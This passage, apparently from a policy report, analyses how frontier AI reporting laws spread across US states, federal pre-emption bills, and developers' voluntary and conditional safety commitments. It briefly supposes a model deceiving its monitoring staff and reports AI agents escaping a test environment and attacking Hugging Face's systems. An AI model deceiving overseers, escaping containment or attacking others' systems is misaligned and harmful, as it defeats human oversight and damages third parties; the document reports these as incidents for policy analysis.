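Their objection points to a danger that is missing from free-riding theory. Suppose that a reporting law costs developers 200 a year and is worth 100 to the country, spread evenly over the population. A state with 4% of the population and no developers gains 4 and pays almost nothing, so it passes the law even though the country loses 100. A state with 12% of the population and most of the developers gains 12 and bears much of the cost, so it refuses. If the law were worth 300, both states would make the same choices, but the second state would be wrong to refuse because the country would gain 100 from the law.

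Illinois is closer to the first state in this example and California to the second, so California's decision is better evidence that the regime is worth having, or at least that it places little burden on developers. The difference between the states may also explain why the laws became stricter as they spread from California, the state with the most developers. Olson's theory would not predict this, because he expected the members with the most at stake to do more than their share. California allows 15 days for an incident report, New York cut this to three, and Illinois added the audit that the other two had dropped. A legislature with few developers among its constituents has less reason to be lenient with them. Later adopters could also build on an accepted text and spend their effort on additions. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

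### Whether the strictest rule governs

Suppose that on the morning of 1 March 2027 a developer has good reason to believe that its model deceived the staff monitoring it in a way that counts as a critical incident. The developer must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by the morning of 4 March. California's deadline is 16 March if 1 March also counts as the date the developer discovered the incident. But once the developer has written the report, it has little reason to wait another twelve days to send it to California, so the 72-hour deadline would probably govern in practice.

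California could also learn of the incident from New York's office, which may pass incident reports to other government bodies. If California kept its own deadline at 15 days and relied on New York's, it would be free-riding in a small way.

The same could happen with audits on a larger scale. The three laws require nearly the same framework and release report, so an auditor who checks compliance in Illinois will also produce good evidence about compliance in California and New York. Anyone can read the published version of the audit. California and New York dropped their own audit provisions before Illinois passed its law, so they cannot have been relying on Illinois's audits at the time. If they now leave auditing to Illinois indefinitely, free-riding will be a more plausible explanation.

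Strict rules spread this way only where a company saves little by treating states differently. A developer is unlikely to write three safety frameworks if one satisfies all three states. Employee rights are easier to separate by state, because a company can give staff protections in one state but not in another.

None of this had happened by December 2026, because only California's law was in force. Public information about the confidential reports will also arrive slowly, with the first anonymised summaries of incidents due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

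### Market size or the same people

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that wants to sell in the EU's large market has to follow its rules there, and may follow them everywhere because running two versions of its business would cost more. Other governments may then copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply. The "Sacramento effect" is the same idea applied to California.

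The first half of this argument fits the states quite well. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will deploy their models in these states as well as elsewhere in the country. Axios had already said much the same of California and New York alone in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Opponents agree that the state laws have a national effect, and object to it. Thierer testified at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation.

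Market size explains why California's law matters in other states, but not why New York passed one too. If developers follow California's rules nationwide, a second state has less reason to legislate. Explaining the copying requires the other half of the argument, that companies which have to comply with one law would like the next to match it. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". This is consistent with a Sacramento effect, but the group might equally have welcomed California's text because it was the weaker of the two on offer.

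CSIS argues that American and European rules probably resemble each other because they developed side by side, with the same experts, advocacy groups and companies helping to draft many of them between late 2023 and 2025. It considers this a likelier explanation than the Brussels effect. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group working on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of another of the code's groups. State legislators also coordinated with one another, and some of the advocacy groups shared funders.

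Other documents confirm the overlap. Bengio was one of the experts who reviewed the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report, as was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office.

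The content of the laws is better evidence against a Brussels effect than the list of names. The states use the compute threshold from Biden's executive order, not the EU's lower one. They also leave out the broader risks to society that the EU covers, such as large-scale manipulation. A legislature copying Brussels would probably have adopted the lower threshold or included the broader risks.

CSIS's account is less convincing about how the laws reached their final form. Many of the same people were active in 2024, when SB 1047 failed, so their presence does not explain why SB 53 succeeded. It also does not explain New York, where a governor replaced one text with a copy of another state's. CSIS partly accepts that copying played a role, since it also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" that quickly drew other bills towards it.

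Shared experts and organisations probably explain why bills in several places called for safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports in the first place, while copying California explains why the final American texts match so closely. The experts' influence had limits. Bommasani and colleagues recommended third-party assessments, but California and New York both dropped mandatory audits when industry opposed them.

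### Where bills stalled

In late 2025, similar bills were pending in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois, according to The New Republic. By July 2026, only the Illinois bill had become law.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, from Republican representative Sarah Lightner, differs from the California template in its coverage, audit and incident-reporting rules. It would apply to developers that have spent $100 million on computing over twelve months and to models that cost more than $5 million in computing. It would require outside audits, as Illinois does, but would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. In June 2026, CSIS considered the bill far from final approval and thought it might move closer to California's text if it advanced. The Massachusetts bill was already close to that text but had not passed either.

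These cases are hard to explain with a single cause. A bill that copied California's law stalled in Massachusetts, and one with a Republican sponsor stalled in Michigan, where each party controls one chamber. Both states can read the documents that developers publish under California's law, so free-riding might have weakened support for the bills. But most state bills fail for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded calendar, and it is hard to tell what stopped a particular bill.

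The three successes are also hard to interpret. California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois have the five largest state economies. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in the three that adopted laws, and Republicans hold them in the other two. Size and party control together fit this record, but their effects can't be tested separately. A law in Texas or Florida would suggest that a large market matters more than party. Several laws in small Democratic states would suggest that party matters more, and would fit the party-based pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found in other state policies.

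New York rewrote its law to follow California's, and Illinois drew on both, so the three adoptions are not independent trials. They show that large states can adopt a common reporting regime without a treaty, a participation threshold or a federal mandate when developers bear most of the cost. They are weak evidence about whether governments would adopt one if they had to pay more of the cost themselves, or if their markets were small enough for a developer to leave.

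## Observed adoption: rival campaigns in the states and the attempt at one federal rule

By mid-2026 the people who had spread California's text from state to state disagreed about what to do next. OpenAI wanted other states to copy the existing laws, while Anthropic wanted new laws to go further. Meanwhile, the Trump administration and some members of Congress were trying to override the state laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them.

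### Who organised the state campaigns

A determined sponsor is evidently not enough to pass a frontier AI law. Scott Wiener wrote California's law and Alex Bores wrote New York's, but the bills sponsored by Barry Finegold in Massachusetts, Sarah Lightner in Michigan and Doug Fiefia in Utah had not become law by early December 2026.

The legislators who sponsored the bills had help from groups that work in more than one state. California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, and Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action did so for SB 53. Secure AI's policy director later testified for the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic also testified for it, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

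State legislators have their own networks. Fiefia, a Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia was also one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June 2026 against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Legislators in 42 states were willing to defend their power to regulate AI, but only three states had passed a frontier reporting law, since getting a bill through two chambers takes much more work than signing a letter.

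### Copying the last law

OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then write into federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says each law should require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that adding further requirements would create a patchwork that regulators would struggle to enforce and that would divert money from safety work, especially at small companies. He would leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who can see classified information.

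His point about small companies is weak for these laws, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. His point about expertise is stronger, because few state agencies could judge on their own whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

The inclusion of audits on Lehane's list is surprising, because California and New York don't require them and Illinois adopted its requirement only nine days before he published the list. OpenAI's common standard therefore matched the strictest law at the time. If the company accepted each addition once a state enacted it, reverse federalism would also gradually make the rules stricter.

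OpenAI has a commercial interest in writing one set of documents and avoiding new duties that might delay its products. Its position has also changed since 2023, when, as CSIS recalls, it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, which would have gone well beyond any of the three state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI praises state lawmaking while its president helps to fund a campaign for federal rules that would override it. She argues that the company mainly wants influence over the drafting, wherever it happens. She also notes that OpenAI asked California to toughen a state law the company had once fought, so it has not always lobbied for weaker rules.

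### Going further than the last law

Anthropic has urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. It supported SB 53, then the Illinois bill with its yearly audit, and then a Massachusetts bill with evaluations every few months. Under this approach, each law sets the minimum for the next.

Anthropic stands to gain commercially as well. It presents itself as a careful developer, and a law requiring tests it already runs would cost it little extra, while its rivals might have to start paying for them. A legal duty also protects companies that would test their models anyway from losing business to those that wouldn't. These incentives don't show that Anthropic's concern about risk is insincere, and its lobbying would probably look the same whether or not it was.

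OpenAI is the most prominent critic of this approach. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, says that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". The approach also gives the strictest state a great deal of power, because if developers follow its rule everywhere, its legislators decide what happens in the other forty-nine states.

The public would learn almost nothing new from another copy of the Illinois law. A stricter law produces new evidence that everyone can read, but it also gives developers another set of rules to follow.

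### Money for both sides

The same disagreement ran through the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit), favours light federal regulation in place of state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also backs it. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

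The companies are less directly involved than these figures suggest. Brockman donates as an individual, and he cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, but on the condition that none of it go toward elections.

The most expensive contest was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a broader AI law in Colorado. Sponsoring an AI law can apparently help or hurt a politician's career, so politicians can't rely on being rewarded for taking the lead. Overall, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading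 the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these results don't show which group was more effective.

The industry split over reporting laws, and people on one side helped pay for the campaign for regulation. Olson's theory would have led us to expect the companies to unite against such laws. The funding still partly fits the theory, because a rich donor who cares a great deal about the outcome is much like Olson's dominant member. But the theory does not explain why Amodei and Brockman, who run similar companies, paid for opposite campaigns.

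### Massachusetts as a test

The Massachusetts Senate had to choose between the two strategies in July 2026. Its leaders had put AI rules into an economic development bill, which at first required large developers to have safety frameworks but left audits to a study commission, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. During two days of debate, senators added both a compliance audit and independent safety testing every four months. They passed the bill on 23 July, according to the Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

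The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the evaluation checks the models themselves. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, a large developer must have an outside evaluator examine its models for every category of catastrophic risk within 30 days of publishing a risk report, and at least every 120 days in any case. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still get a bad evaluation.

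Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that developers would have to publish the findings but that the state could not use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. He argued that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. The evaluation clause sets a schedule but does not require developers to hold back a model until the evaluator finishes, so any delay would come from the work involved or from fear of a bad result. Google also opposed the language, while safety groups supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

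The Senate chose the stricter course, but it is only one of three bodies that have to agree. Governor Maura Healey had left AI safeguards out of her own version of the bill and was trying to attract AI companies to the state. State House News Service's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reports that she called for federal regulation of AI in September. She may want a federal rule as well as a state one, or she may want a federal rule instead so that she can avoid signing the state one.

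The bill then went to a committee of six members from the two chambers, who have to agree on a single text. As of 16 November, they had given no sign of progress. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) describes little urgency, because the deadline for a vote is 5 January 2027. Neither chamber held a roll call in the week of 23 November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). The bill was still pending at the start of December, so the test had no result yet.

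Even a final vote will be hard to interpret, because the same bill authorises $575 million of spending, changes the housing rules and lets towns bring back happy hour. Legislators might pass it without caring about AI, or reject it over something else. If it passes with the evaluations intact, other states will be able to read the results without requiring evaluations of their own. They would be more tempted to free-ride than they were after California's law, because outsiders would learn more from the evaluations than from a company's own summary.

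### Federal pressure on individual states

Congress's first attempt at pre-emption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal rule in their place. Negotiators considered shortening this to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

The administration then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This gives states a selective incentive not to adopt such laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues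 that the president has no power to eliminate state laws. But a lawsuit costs a state money and creates doubt about its law long before a judge rules.

Colorado was an early target. In 2024 it passed what WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law. The law would have required risk assessments to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and so did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

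A state with an unusual law has to defend it alone. In the ten-party example, suppose that a lawsuit adds 3 to the total cost of adoption, and that parties with matching laws share this expense equally. A lone adopter's cost rises from 4.5 to 7.5. Five adopters would each have a cost of 5.1 and a benefit of 5, so they would no longer gain by adopting. The smallest group that gains would have six members, each with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 6. Matching laws also carry a shared risk, because if a court strikes down one of them, opponents can use the ruling to argue against the rest.

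Colorado's experience is only partly relevant to frontier reporting. Its law applied to the many businesses that use AI to make decisions, so it had more opponents than a law covering a few large developers. Legislators might also have rewritten it even without the lawsuits. None of the narrower laws in California, New York and Illinois had been repealed as of December.

Utah is a closer comparison. Fiefia's bill used the same compute threshold, revenue test and 15-day deadline for incident reports as California's law, and also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill went no further. It might have failed for some other reason at a different time, but the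 letter explains its failure more directly than free-riding does. Utah's voters did not seem to hold the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### From a freeze to a federal rule

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would pre-empt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, it would impose federal duties closely modelled on the state laws. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation every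 six months to check their compliance and judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks.

Sources disagree about how the draft would have affected the existing laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says that the draft would not have overridden them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that it would probably have affected those laws most. The second reading fits the draft better, because the draft would have barred states from "continuing in effect" any law of this kind.

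Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's pre-emption clause. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has claimed.

| Proposal | Federal reporting duties | Effect on state reporting laws | Progress by early December 2026 |
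|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | States could not enforce them for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Yes, with outside checks every six months | States could not enforce laws on model development for three years | The sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, with yearly audits | States could not impose new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | In committee |
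| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Yes, with wider incident reporting | Stricter state laws would survive | No full text |

### What depends on a single vote

A single federal law would replace differing state rules with one set of definitions, one deadline and one office to report to. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules burden small firms most and could lead some services to leave a state. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little evidence about the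 savings from pre-empting three nearly identical laws that apply to a handful of companies.

The drawback of a single federal rule is that no state could correct a bad choice by Congress. The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but, for the heavier duties, replaces the states' revenue test with one that requires revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A hypothetical company with revenues of $600 million and AI spending of $800 million would have to publish a safety framework under all three state laws but not under the federal one. A hypothetical start-up with revenues of $60 million and AI spending of $2 billion would have to publish one under the federal law but not under the state laws. Either test may be reasonable.

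Several state laws are also less likely to all be repealed than a single federal law. Suppose that five states have reporting laws and that each law has a 5% chance of repeal every year. Each law has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, as would a federal law with the same yearly risk. If the repeals are independent, the chance that at least one state law lasts ten years is 99%. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because one party or lobbying campaign can weaken several state laws together, and because repealing a federal law requires the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president.

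A federal rule is more likely to be quietly weakened than repealed. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, so one official could exempt companies from their duties without a vote in Congress. The bill offers some protection by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce the law themselves.

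Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan tries to answer this objection in the November revision with "floor pre-emption", under which a federal minimum displaces only weaker state laws. Every state would get at least the federal rule and could still set stricter requirements, so the patchwork of state laws could continue. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as stricter. Michigan's bill, for example, is stricter than California's law in requiring outside audits but weaker in leaving incident reporting to the developer.

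### After the midterms

The November elections made broad pre-emption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte. WilmerHale expects Maria Cantwell, who has opposed overriding state laws with a comprehensive federal one, to chair the Senate committee that handles most AI bills. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had asked Congress in September to prohibit pre-emption of state AI laws.

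A law that leaves stricter state rules standing would also be hard to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must also survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. If every member voted, an override would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In Tsebelis's terms, there may be few or no laws that all the veto players prefer to the status quo.

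But the state laws give Congress something to bargain over. If Congress does nothing, they stay in force and more may follow, so companies that want uniform rules have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for them. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that pressure from the states had made her more optimistic about a federal law. On 1 December, though, Fiefia, Schruers and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

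### Federal oversight without a statute

The administration began overseeing frontier models in 2026 without waiting for Congress. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials could assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* describes the framework as a request for 30 days of access.

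On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

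A developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products for nearly three weeks had a strong reason to volunteer for government testing. The government can apply such pressure to one company at a time, so it may obtain test access that a reporting law would not. But such pressure is a poor basis for a common regime, because developers cannot be sure officials will treat them alike. Lehane wrote in July that the government was already testing models before it had finished the framework, and asked for a consistent and repeatable process. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

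State regulators and the public therefore learn little from this testing, however thorough it is. Another president could also end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement.

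## Observed adoption: AI developers' shared commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have made several joint promises about safety and reporting. Most carry no penalty for breaking them, so each company decides whether to join and whether to keep its promises.

### Who signed what

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to Longterm Wiki.

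The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, but a company that holds back a model could lose its lead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, still including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced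 on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. The company objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have agreed to tell one another about flaws that could make a model unsafe, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident they had reported. Only members receive this information, so a company must join to benefit from it. A member could still receive information without sharing any, and nobody outside the Forum would know.

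In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drafted by a domestic industry alliance. Some of these, such as red-team testing, also appear in the Seoul commitments.

The table shows where nine developers stood in mid-2026. The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where the highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | Published a safety framework | Index score |
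|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | No public position | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | One chapter | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | No | 0.47 |
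| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | 0.33 |

Mistral signed everything and came last, while Meta refused the EU code and came fourth.

### Whether signing changed anything

The index's researchers collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two companies that did not sign average 0.67. The four best signatories account for the whole gap, since the other three (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.62. The index also counts signing as one of its indicators, which favours signatories.

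The dates when companies published their frameworks are better evidence. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit, so when these three signed, they promised something they had already done. Meta and xAI published theirs after signing. Z.ai and Mistral still had not published one by June 2026, two years after the summit. Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office a framework in confidence, but the Seoul promise was to publish one.

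So the pledge prompted at most two of the seven, Meta and xAI, to publish. It may not have prompted even those two, since both could already anticipate EU rules. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies produced fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Four developers had agreed earlier, at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

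The most systematic study of compliance covers the pledges that companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They then looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024.

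The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had joined only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could have met the others without publishing anything. It might also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on security don't mainly develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can confirm than of how companies behave.

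The six Frontier Model Forum members had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. The Forum may have helped them, but they are also among the richest developers and under the most scrutiny. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they did that they would not have done without it. The White House pledges did not require this. They were also loosely worded. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that released a model no better than its rivals' could argue that the pledges did not apply.

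### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic explains its change of policy in almost the same terms as Olson. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic lists recommendations for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

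The earlier commitment was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without one. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the safeguard would not add much to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since updated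 its framework, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

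Developers' commitments to reporting have held up better than their commitments to restraint. The same four companies still publish frameworks, and Anthropic's new policy added a roadmap of its safety goals and a regular risk report. Anthropic promises to publish both regardless of what its rivals do. This is what the formal models would predict.

Anthropic says it fears being the only company to bear the expense of strong safeguards. This is a problem of trust, which better information about rivals could solve. Strictly speaking, then, the companies are not admitting to free-riding, but one that simply wanted to avoid the expense would have every reason to describe itself the same way. Observers can tell the two motives apart only if rivals adopt strong safeguards and the company then has to do what it promised.

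#### How a conditional clause works

In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn 4 a period if both keep a safeguard and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that developer earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single period, this is a prisoners' dilemma.

Now suppose that each developer looks ten periods ahead and has a clause that lets it drop the safeguard once it discovers that the other has done so. If both keep the safeguard, each earns 40. If one drops it secretly and the other finds out after d periods, the first earns

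5 × d + 1 × (10 − d) = 10 + 4d

This is more than 40 only if the secret lasts at least eight periods. The clause therefore helps keep both developers' safeguards in place if each soon sees what the other is doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Without the clause, a developer could drop its safeguard and count on the other to keep its own.

The same clause can also end cooperation by mistake. Suppose each period has a 5% chance that one developer wrongly concludes the other has dropped the safeguard, and neither restores it afterwards. The chance that both still have it after ten periods is 60%. If better reports cut the risk of a mistake to 1%, that chance rises to 90%.

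With more developers, the least careful one matters most. Five companies might each be willing to keep a safeguard as long as everyone else does, but a sixth that never wanted it would free them all to drop it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage only a little, because a standard just above the laxest company's can still be very low. The threat that others will also drop a safeguard doesn't deter a company that thinks the safeguard is pointless.

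Anthropic has also made some commitments that take effect only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition is much like a participation threshold, but it depends even more on good information, because a company that is unsure what its rivals are doing can wait.

The EU has started to restrict these clauses. At a meeting with the code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A German trade report, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, adds that the office had not yet decided how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe.

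#### A developer that paused alone

OpenAI unilaterally held back some of its training in the summer of 2026, which a simple free-riding theory would not predict. In July, about 1,200 AI agents running on its models escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

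OpenAI paused partly to protect itself. It had just lost control of its models, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pause is good evidence that a developer will act alone when the danger is obvious and the blame would fall on it. It is weaker evidence of how developers will handle risks that are uncertain or that they all share. OpenAI has since argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and has proposed shared limits that each developer would have to meet before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal leaves open where the limits would be.

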